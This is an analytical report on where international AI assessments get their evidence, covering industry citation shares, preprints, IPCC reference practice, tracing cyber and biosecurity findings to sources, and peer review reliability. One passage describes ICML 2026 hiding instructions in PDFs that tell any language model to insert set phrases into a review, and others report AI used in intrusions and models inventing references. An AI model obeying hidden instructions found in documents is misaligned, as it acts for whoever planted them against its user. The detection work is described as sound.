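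Companies' share of AI models is far higher than their share of papers. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 93 of the 102 notable models released in 2025, or 91.2%. Academia produced two, industry and academia together five, and others two. OpenAI accounted for 20, Google for 14 and Alibaba for 11. The UN panel cites the 91% figure in its preliminary report. This figure is a poor baseline for an assessment's sources because it counts models rather than papers. Measured against it, an assessment with 35% industry sources would have a ratio of about 0.4 and seem to neglect companies badly.

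But a count of models is a poor measure of who produces the evidence about them. Once a company has released a model, outsiders can write hundreds of papers about it. In 2025, 47 of the 102 notable models were available through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model, and companies released others with weights that anyone could download. Researchers can also study what AI does in schools, workplaces or elections without building a model. A release can also add very little evidence. Developers kept the training code of 81 of the 102 models private, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size and training data of some of their largest systems.

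The list of models is selective too, because Epoch AI compiles it by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. Advancing the state of the art now takes enormous computing power, so these criteria probably favour large companies. The 91% is more useful as a rough guide to who holds information that outsiders cannot get, such as training records, internal test results and logs of how people use a model. The supply explanation is strong for those subjects but weak for the effects of AI in a classroom.

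Industry's share of the most-cited research has fallen while its share of models has risen. Of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications, Stanford HAI attributes 17 to industry for 2021, 19 for 2022 and six for 2024. The 2024 figure could still change, because new papers take time to collect citations. It also seems to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Even so, companies now dominate model building but do not write most of the most-cited papers.

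Some of that decline may come from companies publishing elsewhere. Gnewuch and colleagues found that the industry-funded share of papers at leading AI conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies are moving to arXiv and their own websites, and note that Meta released its report on the LLaMA model only on arXiv. If they are right, databases of conference papers increasingly understate how much research companies publish.

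### How often other researchers cite company-funded papers

Writers of an assessment rarely choose at random from everything published. They tend to start from well-known papers, and company-funded papers are better known than most. For 49,811 papers published at ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, Gnewuch and colleagues report these citation figures:

| Funding acknowledged in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
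|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Industry-funded papers make up 9.6% of the papers but receive about 22% of the citations, calculated by multiplying the number of papers by the mean citations per paper. If an assessment's writers chose from these papers in proportion to how often other people cite them, industry funding would therefore have a representation ratio of about 2.3, even if the writers ignored who funded each paper. They would be reproducing a selection already made by the research community as a whole.

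The table does not show why the papers attract citations. Companies fund widely used tools and datasets, which later papers routinely cite, and they hire researchers who are already prominent. Funding type is also a poor predictor of how often any single paper is cited. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

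The study's title also claims "Greater Insularity" for company-funded papers, meaning that they cite one another more, but the measured effect is small. The share of their citations that goes to other industry-funded papers is two percentage points above the average share across the three funding groups. The other two groups favour papers from their own group even more strongly. Assessment writers who follow the references in company papers are therefore unlikely to be led only to more company research.

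The bias towards recent work, the third claim in the title, is real but small. Cited works are on average 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with public or non-profit funding and about 5.0 in papers without funding. The first two averages differ by less than two months. All of these results cover only funding that authors acknowledged, and they stop in 2022, before most of the company documents in the 2026 list existed.

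### Preprints in other writing on AI policy

Preprints need a separate baseline. According to Stanford HAI, about 24% of AI publications in 2024 were in repositories such as arXiv, 47% in journals and 23.5% in conferences. The repository share will probably fall as journals and conferences publish some of the preprints.

Another kind of baseline is what other people cite when they write for governments about AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies. The sample was 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI, excluding duplicates, mass campaigns and anything under two pages. A language model extracted the citations. When tested on documents that people had annotated, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and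 about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

The researchers recorded whether each research article had passed peer review by the date of the comment. Preprints accounted for 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%. The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% for civil society organisations. A few organisations that cite unusually many or few preprints can shift a group's average considerably, and the differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for repeat comments from the same organisation.

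This result favours the supply explanation for preprints. Campaigners and companies want different things from regulators, but neither group clearly relies on preprints more than the other. An assessment in which about 40% of the research articles are preprints would therefore be similar to other writing on AI policy. However, the test could have missed moderate differences, and commenters of every type might share a preference for preprints. The 41.9% share is also about 1.7 times the 24% repository share. Much of that gap probably comes from timing, because people who comment on new rules cite new research, which has had less time to pass review.

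Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. If that rate also held for the often-cited preprints, about 24% of the citations to research articles would still be to work with no peer-reviewed version.

Tran and colleagues calculated the 41.9% for research articles only, not for whole reference lists. Websites were the largest category of source in their data, and for a business comment of typical length, the model predicted 83% fewer research articles than websites. Company blog posts and technical reports can fall under websites, so the percentage excludes much of the material that makes AI assessments unusual. Someone using it as a baseline has to remove system cards, news, government reports and web pages from the assessment's list, then count preprints among the remaining papers.

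Tran and colleagues also found that, among commenters, universities cited their own research most often, at 40% of the works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 39% of universities' (178 of 462). Companies do publish in reviewed venues, but these figures suggest that the in-house research they cite to regulators is more often unreviewed. The researchers describe this result as exploratory, and the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

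Another frequently quoted figure is easy to misread. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched Web of Science, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, for papers containing the words "AI" and "policy". They then counted the papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint:

| Region | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
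| Europe | 4.8% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

Simon Suh later replaced this preprint with a version co-written with Daniene Byrne, which Tran and colleagues cite for a rise from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. They call its 40% nearly identical to their own 41.9%. But if the later version kept the same measure, the two percentages measure different things. Suppose ten papers have 50 references each, and four of the papers each cite one preprint. The rate is 40% by the measure Suh and colleagues used, but preprints are only 4 of the 500 references, or 0.8%.

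The growth still shows that authors in reviewed venues increasingly accept preprints as sources, but its size is less certain. The 2015 figures rest on nine papers across all three regions. The search probably also returned many papers unrelated to government, because "policy" is a machine learning term for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. And the text of the withdrawn version does not match its tables. It gives 48.1% for Europe in 2024, while the table has 633 of 1,647 papers, or 38.4%.

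### The climate panel's reference lists

People often hold up the IPCC as the model for an international assessment of AI, and much of its reputation comes from its reliance on peer-reviewed research. Edwards, an IPCC author, notes in the chapter *Peer Review* that the panel's latest volume on physical science cites more than 14,000 publications and that most of the literature in its assessments has already passed journal review. But the peer-reviewed share varies greatly between volumes.

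The best figures by volume are for the panel's 2001 report, which had about 14,000 references. In a guest blog post, *Gray Literature in the IPCC TAR*, Bjurström (2010) found that 62% of them were journal articles. The share was 84% in the volume by Working Group I, on the physical science of the climate, and 36% in the volume by Working Group III, on ways to reduce emissions. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, was in between, with a majority of journal articles. Bjurström and Polk (2011) later studied the same report in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, published in the journal *Climatic Change*.

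The gap between 84% and 36% has a good deal to do with where different fields publish. Natural scientists write mainly journal articles, while social scientists also write books, which were much more common among Working Group III's references. Bjurström adds that social scientists had less money for climate research and sent less of their work to peer review, and that only 12% of the whole report's references came from the social sciences.

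Technology also affects the share of non-journal sources. Reports by governments and businesses seemed more common in Working Group III's volume, and about three-quarters of the references in its chapter on the potential of technologies to cut emissions were not journal articles. Companies and ministries know what a power plant costs, or how quickly manufacturers can improve an engine, before academics do. The chapter on insurance and financial services had the highest non-journal share in Working Group II's volume and cited newspapers and magazines more than other chapters. Both chapters dealt with practical questions, and the people who could answer them seldom wrote for journals.

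Bjurström's non-journal category includes conference papers, books and the panel's own earlier reports, some of which had gone through review. Applying the climate rule to the 2026 safety report would put "Attention Is All You Need", a conference paper, in the same category as a newspaper article. A fair comparison has to count papers from the main AI conferences together with journal articles.

The available count for the panel's 2007 report comes from No Frakking Consensus (2010), a blog hostile to the IPCC. It published a "citizen audit" in which 5,587 of 18,531 references, or 30%, did not come from peer-reviewed journals, and 21 of the 44 chapters received an "F". The organisers wanted to embarrass the panel, and their grades reflect that. Still, their 30% is lower than the 38% of non-journal references that Bjurström found in the 2001 report, and not wildly different from it. The organisers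 were disputing claims that nearly everything in the report was peer-reviewed, and both counts support them on that narrow point.

The AI assessments have more in common with Working Group III than with Working Group I. They cover a technology that firms develop and measures that firms and governments take, and much of the information first appears in company documents. Using the 84% as a standard would make almost any assessment of AI look poorly sourced. For a chapter on technical safeguards, the closest climate counterpart is the chapter on technologies for cutting emissions, where only about a quarter of the references were journal articles.

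## Tracing individual findings back to their sources

A ministry drafting a cybersecurity policy may need only two or three of an assessment's findings, and the sources behind those can be quite different from the reference list as a whole. By a hand count, the 2026 safety report's section on cyberattacks introduces 86 references (entries 442 to 527), and 28 of them (33%) have an asterisk, the same share as in the first 280 entries. But Bengio and colleagues cite four references for the section's main finding about real attacks, that state-backed groups use AI systems in their operations, and all four are reports by AI companies.

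A total can also exaggerate how much an assessment depends on industry. One of the 28 asterisked entries is the source of a diagram showing the stages of a cyberattack. It counts as much towards the 33% as a report that is the only evidence for a finding. Tracing each finding to its sources takes longer than counting entries, but it shows which sources matter to a conclusion.

### The procedure

1. Choose a finding that readers are likely to act on and copy its exact wording. If it comes from an executive summary without citations, find the matching passage in the body.
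2. Split it up if it makes more than one statement. List the references printed beside each statement, and write "none" where there are none.
3. Open each reference and find out who produced the data, meaning who ran the test, held the logs or counted the cases. If the reference took the statement from another source, open that one too, and continue until you reach whoever made the observation.
4. Merge references that report the same data.
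5. Note what each producer could gain from the statement, and who paid for the work. Then label the statement.

A statement is sole-source if all its cited evidence comes from one company or from parties with the same interest. It is corroborated if someone without that interest collected separate data that support it. It is independent if nobody who produced the data has a stake in the product or company. The labels describe where the evidence came from, not whether the statement is true.

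The fourth step is easy to forget. Entries 463 and 518 in the 2026 safety report have different titles, dates and author lists, but both link to the same preprint, which was evidently renamed. A reader who saw both numbers cited for one sentence would think two studies supported it.

### The UN panel's box on cyber capabilities

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a two-page box on "dangerous cybercapabilities". Most of it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix security flaws in important software.

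Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, criticised the box within a week of publication in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026), on his blog flyingpenguin. He writes that it rests on references 16 (a technical report by Anthropic's own testers), 17 (Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing) and 72 (a blog post by Mozilla). He describes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as a participant in Project Glasswing. He wants the panel to stop accepting claims about capabilities on a vendor's word alone.

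The reference numbers printed in the box are actually 17, 72 and 229. Reference 16 appears elsewhere in the report, on pages 12 and 23. Reference 229 is the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the panel cites for risks beyond computing, such as help with biological threats. It came out six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it cannot support anything about that model. Several of the most striking statements in the box have no reference at all:

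| Statement in the box | Reference printed | Who produced the data | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and large institutions began a joint defensive effort in April 2026 | 17 | Anthropic | Sole-source |
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg | None | Anthropic | Sole-source |
| Firefox went from 20–30 security fixes a month to 423 | 72 | Mozilla, using Anthropic's model | Sole-source |
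| New models scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws | None | Probably Anthropic, as few others had access | Probably sole-source |
| Advanced models could help private actors with biological threats | 229 | Various, as summarised in the Key Update | Needs further tracing |

Ottenheimer is therefore wrong about the printed numbers but largely right about the origin of the material. Stanislav Fort mentions the same OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) when he summarises Anthropic's technical report, which is reference 16. The panel seems to have used that report in the box without citing it there. Ottenheimer also writes that the panel cited nothing later than the launch material, but the Mozilla post dates from May.

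The Firefox figure is the hardest to label. Mozilla doesn't sell Mythos and is best placed to count the fixes in its own browser. But it had privileged access to the model and has its own reasons to present Firefox as newly secure, so "sole-source" seems the safer label. Someone without a stake could check the count against Firefox's public security notices. The panel also describes the rise to 423 as a 1,000% surge, but from a baseline of between 20 and 30 the increase is at least 1,300%. The error makes Anthropic's model look less impressive, so it doesn't suggest favouritism, but it does suggest that nobody recalculated the number.

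The panel obscures its source by describing Glasswing as an effort "between frontier AI developers and major technology and financial institutions", when the reference is one company's announcement. On page 15 of the same report, the panel warns that without independent testing "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". That warning is about safety, while the box is mainly about capability, where a company has more reason to exaggerate. But readers depend on the developer in both cases, and the panel doesn't repeat the warning in the box, where they need it.

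### The evidence against the box

Contrary evidence was public nearly three months before the panel published. Fort works at AISLE, a security company that builds its own AI system for finding software flaws. He tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on code containing the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. He tried eight on a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and all of them found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole publicly described attack, another model came close, and the rest did worse, including Qwen3 32B, which had handled the FreeBSD flaw well but labelled the OpenBSD code "robust".

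Fort gave the models a large advantage by isolating the faulty code for them. He acknowledges that his tests don't show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves. None of them proposed the method Mythos used to attack FreeBSD, which split the attack across 15 separate requests. After the article appeared, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b reported the repaired version as safe in all three runs. A model that reports flaws in any code it is given will also flag code that is actually faulty, so the perfect score on FreeBSD is weaker evidence than it first seems.

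A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026), objects that AISLE also gave the models a description of the flaw and hints about its type. Fort's article mentions only the isolated code and some background on how it works, and he has published the full transcripts, so readers can check what the models were given. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model* (2026), reports that a program called nano-analyzer repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw when it used small models to search a whole codebase instead of hand-picked code.

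An outside test, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* (2026), ran the same program on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. It turned up on a re-run, but among so many false alarms that it was easy to overlook. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* (2026), the group Vidoc also tested other models on the OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reproduced it in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

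AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's main conclusion, that "the moat is the system, not the model", because it builds a system around other companies' models. It has since promoted its product on a page titled "Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE, where it says it was credited with finding five flaws in an April release of the encryption software OpenSSL, compared with Anthropic's one. The same page quotes the creator of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as calling the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing". He would be a better source than AISLE, but anyone citing his opinion should get it from him directly, since AISLE's page is a competitor's sales material.

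Since AISLE and Anthropic have opposing interests, the points on which they agree are fairly reliable. Fort writes that the kind of results Anthropic describes are real. He also compares one model's suggested repair with the actual OpenBSD patch, so OpenBSD's developers evidently accepted the flaw as genuine. But he disputes that finding such flaws takes a restricted frontier model. Ottenheimer goes too far when he calls the OpenBSD example disproven, because a second model's success with the isolated code doesn't mean that the first model failed to find the flaw. That success does weaken the panel's conclusion from the example, that these abilities are concentrating in a small part of the technology sector. The panel could have corroborated the flaws by citing the OpenBSD and FFmpeg projects, and could have noted the disagreement about smaller models in one sentence.

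### Who can see attackers using AI

Early in the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that, according to security analyses by AI companies, malicious actors and state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyber operations. The sentence itself attributes the finding to the companies, which is better practice than the UN panel followed in its box. The four references are OpenAI reports from February and June 2025, a Google Cloud report, and an Anthropic report from August 2025. Each company described misuse of its own service, so these are at least three separate sets of observations. But all three companies develop AI models and gain from appearing vigilant, so the finding is sole-source under the definition above.

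Only the company that runs a model can see accounts and prompts. Victims and the security firms they hire see what the attacker left behind, and can sometimes tell that a model probably wrote it. Bengio and colleagues quote CrowdStrike, a security firm, on a data-destroying script that a language model had "likely" written, and Palo Alto Networks' research team on AI-generated content in a self-spreading program. These firms sell security services, so they benefit from alarm about attacks of any kind, but they have no particular reason to protect or promote OpenAI's models. Their reports partly corroborate the statement that attackers use AI, but are much weaker evidence of which states are behind the attackers or which models the attackers used.

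Government agencies could be better sources, but the ones cited in this section provide less evidence than their names suggest. The 2024 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on AI's near-term impact is mainly a forecast. A table quotes the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment on foreign influence campaigns, but the quotation doesn't mention AI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is more useful. Bengio and colleagues cite it together with Google for the statement that AI has mostly accelerated or scaled up existing kinds of attack. The ENISA reference corroborates this if the agency drew on its own incident data, but adds nothing if it was summarising reports by Google and other companies, as agencies' overviews often do. A reader would have to follow ENISA's own citations to find out.

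None of these observers can detect attackers who download an open model and run it on their own machines, unless the attackers leave traces. The companies' reports therefore can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, even if every case in them is accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", because an apparent increase may have other causes.

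One figure in the section depends entirely on a single company. In November 2025, "one AI developer" reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Readers have to look up entry 475 to learn that the developer was Anthropic. A victim could have confirmed the intrusion, but only Anthropic had the logs needed to estimate how much of the work its models did. The mid-2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents is better documented, because Hugging Face and METR also supplied evidence.

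Findings about cyber defence are often easier to corroborate. Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for the statement that Google's Big Sleep agent identified a serious flaw in a database engine: a Google post and the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The government entry shows that the flaw exists, though probably not that an AI system found it. Bengio and colleagues also report that one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. DARPA knew where the flaws were and wasn't selling any of the systems, so it could score them without relying on a developer's account.

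### Biological safeguards and a laboratory trial

Bengio and colleagues also report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. As evidence, they cite only documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all marked with asterisks. OpenAI called its decision on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 although its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an internal early warning.

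The first statement in this finding is that the companies added safeguards. They are the natural source for their own decisions, and outsiders can test the safeguards by trying to get around them, as some researchers have done. The second statement is that the companies' tests did not establish whether the models could help a novice. Outsiders have much less opportunity to check this, because the companies designed the tests and chose which details to publish.

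The next pages of the safety report cite a "recently published real-world uplift study" in which AI systems gave substantial help. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. The reference for this one is entry 33, the Anthropic document already cited for the decision on Claude Opus 4, so it is not the outside support it appears to be. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with two earlier studies, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, which found little or no effect. They add that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, had helped fund another study whose results were not yet out.

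That study was almost certainly *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published 15 days after the safety report. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. They included the Claude Opus 4 series, so the trial tested the kind of model for which Anthropic had chosen stronger safeguards.

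The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers planned a combined analysis of all the tasks only after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

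The trial was too small to refute the companies' warnings. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data were still compatible with a 2.6-fold effect, so the trial couldn't rule out meaningful help. It also covered a different stage from Anthropic's study, which used stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Both results could be correct if AI helps more with planning and purchasing than with laboratory work. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger ones available now.

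The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication and was consulted on the design. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests. No author lists an AI developer as an employer, so the paper counts as non-industry, but the funding column should list "industry", with a note on the board seats.

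Several features of the trial limit what a funder could have influenced. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, an independent statistician assigned the participants, and the analysis code is public. It is also unclear which result the companies would have preferred, because a large effect would have justified their safeguards but made their products look dangerous.

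The asterisks do not show this connection. Bengio and colleagues leave both of the Frontier Model Forum's own documents (entries 546 and 558) unmarked, although they describe the forum as an industry consortium in the text. The most alarming result from outside the companies comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, whose entry also has no asterisk. On this test of virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at solving laboratory problems. This less industry-connected source suggested greater danger than the industry-funded trial did, probably because answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

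The sources also have people in common. Jasper Götting, first author of the virology test, sat on the committee that decided which participants to include in one of the trial's analyses. He and Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who works at METR, both informally reviewed the safety report. None of this is improper in such a small field, but the sources are less separate than readers might assume from their different publishers.

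### Tests by non-profits and governments

The UN panel's figure for how quickly the length of software tasks AI systems can complete is doubling comes from METR, and it doesn't depend on company data in the same way. It is independent under the definition above because METR runs the tests itself, and a developer has little control over what METR finds once its model is on the market.

The evidence still comes mainly from METR. Besides METR's blog post and conference paper, the panel cites a web page that METR updates with new models. The panel also prints a chart adapted from Epoch AI, which shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 to 4.6 months after October 2024, but Epoch based that chart on METR's measurements. Someone counting references could easily mistake one set of measurements for four separate sources. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of ordinary programming, all four have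 the same problem.

Epoch's own index, on the other half of the same chart, provides better corroboration. It combines about 40 tests of AI systems, and its yearly gain rose from 8.1 to 15.3 points after April 2024. This supports the view that progress sped up, and the index uses mostly different tasks, but it can't confirm METR's doubling times. A careful coder would also check whether METR's tasks are among the 40 before treating the two sources as separate.

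Government laboratories can test models directly and have no product to sell. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests of cyber skills can understate real risk, because a model may get stuck on something that a real attacker could easily help it past. They cite an industry preprint, a preprint on OpenAI's o1 model by Ristea and colleagues, and a May 2024 update from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is a government laboratory, and its own evaluations corroborate the finding.

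Some of the institute's staff serve in the safety report's secretariat, and one of Ristea's co-authors, Vasilios Mavroudis, belongs to the report's writing group. These connections matter less here than they would for a finding in a company's favour, because neither the institute nor Mavroudis has an obvious reason to want cyber tests to look unreliable.

### Assessments that cite each other

Reference 21 in the UN panel's list is the preprint of the 2026 safety report. The panel cites it at least six times, on subjects ranging from AI systems' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to the weakness of current AI governance. The panel also cites it for the remark about developer goodwill.

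Such citations don't show where the evidence originally came from. The UN panel's list has no asterisks, and the panel gives no page numbers when it cites the safety report. Someone coding the list would correctly record reference 21 as non-industry. But many statements in the safety report rest on company documents, which are not counted in the UN panel's total when it cites the summary.

The UN panel warns that people could misuse powerful open models for "the automated generation of sophisticated malware", citing reference 21, the safety report, and one other work. The safety report says that "security researchers" have identified malicious software that, while running, contacts an AI service for code to evade antivirus programs. Its source for this, entry 445, is a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The observation therefore came from Google, two citations back from the UN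 text, and the safety report's cyber section cites no other observer for this case.

The description also changed between the two assessments. Bengio and colleagues call the software experimental and say that defenders can disrupt it easily, because the AI provider can suspend the attacker's account. They add that current models are too large to build into malware. The UN panel refers to sophisticated malware and to open models, where no provider can cut off access. The panel presents this as a possibility, and its other reference may support the claim, but the case Google observed does not.

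The UN panel's executive summary says, without a reference, that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The matching passage is on page 33, where a footnote explains that OpenAI reports almost a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, that other companies report hundreds of millions, and that no provider publishes a combined figure. The reference beside it, number 214, is an OpenAI communication that accompanied a $110 billion private funding round. The figure may well be right, but it came from companies with a strong interest in reporting large numbers.

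The UN published the executive summary in all six of its official languages but the full report only in English and French, as Ottenheimer noticed and the panel's web page confirms. An official working from the Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish summary sees the billion-user figure without its footnote or reference, and has to use the English or French report to trace it.

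## What the absence of peer review says about a source

The laboratory trial with 153 novices, METR's first report on long software tasks, and Anthropic's account of its own model's cyber skills all came out without peer review. Someone who took "not peer-reviewed" as a warning would distrust all three equally. How much distrust is reasonable depends on what reviewers of AI research catch and on what an assessment would lose by waiting for peer review.

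### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees each time reviewed the same papers, to see whether they would reach the same decisions. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2021 repeat they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%). Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

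In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. Acceptance at a leading conference is therefore informative, since it made a second acceptance about three times as likely. But about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the process.

Few of these disagreements seem to have been about errors. The organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they turned down only four papers for that reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, but assessment writers care more about whether the paper's results are right. The 23% figure therefore probably overstates how unreliable review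 is for their purpose.

Reviewers are not necessarily good at finding errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

More recent figures are estimates from public review scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another of the largest AI conferences. Its method separates differences in paper quality from differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend, even though submissions grew 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors hadn't withdrawn. The true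 ICLR figure may therefore be a little higher than the estimate.

Individual reviewers agree even less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers ranked two papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The standard also varies by subject. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICLR papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their research area.

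### Machine-written reviews

AI systems now write part or all of many peer reviews of AI papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899 of 75,800) were AI-generated. The labels come from Pangram, which makes AI-text detection software, though the researchers also checked them. They found that AI reviewers lack the variety of views of human reviewers. If AI writes more of the reviews, committees could agree more often without catching more mistakes.

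In 2026, ICML tried to control reviewers' use of language models by banning some reviewers from using them and letting others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

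That was only about 1% of all reviews, but the method mostly catches people who paste a PDF into a language model and copy out the answer. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Among those with limited permission, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use.

Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies and found almost no effect on decisions, with 27.0% of papers accepted under one policy and 26.5% under the other. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of policy, but it is much weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because reviewers in both groups used AI and neither policy allowed a model to judge the paper.

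### Invented references in accepted papers

Language models sometimes invent references, which have become a convenient test of how closely reviewers read. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. One reference listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe". GPTZero, the company that found the references, has a commercial interest because it sells detection tools, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. According to Fortune (2026), NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag such references.

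The problem goes well beyond one conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 111 million references, provides the best evidence for comparing reviewed with unreviewed work. It counted references that matched no known publication, then subtracted the rate from before language models came into use to remove ordinary typing and indexing errors. By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed journal articles. The estimate for bioRxiv's preprints was lower than either, at 0.21%.

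Differences between fields could explain those gaps, so Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references. About 85% of the invented references remained. arXiv's moderators let through only slightly fewer, an estimated 79%, though checking reference lists isn't their job.

An invented reference seldom changes a paper's main result, but it is one of the easiest errors to find. When one appears in a published paper, it suggests that reviewers and editors don't check many references. ACL, the main language-processing conference, now rejects papers with invented references without a full review, and ICLR does the same with papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it.

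### How many preprints later pass review

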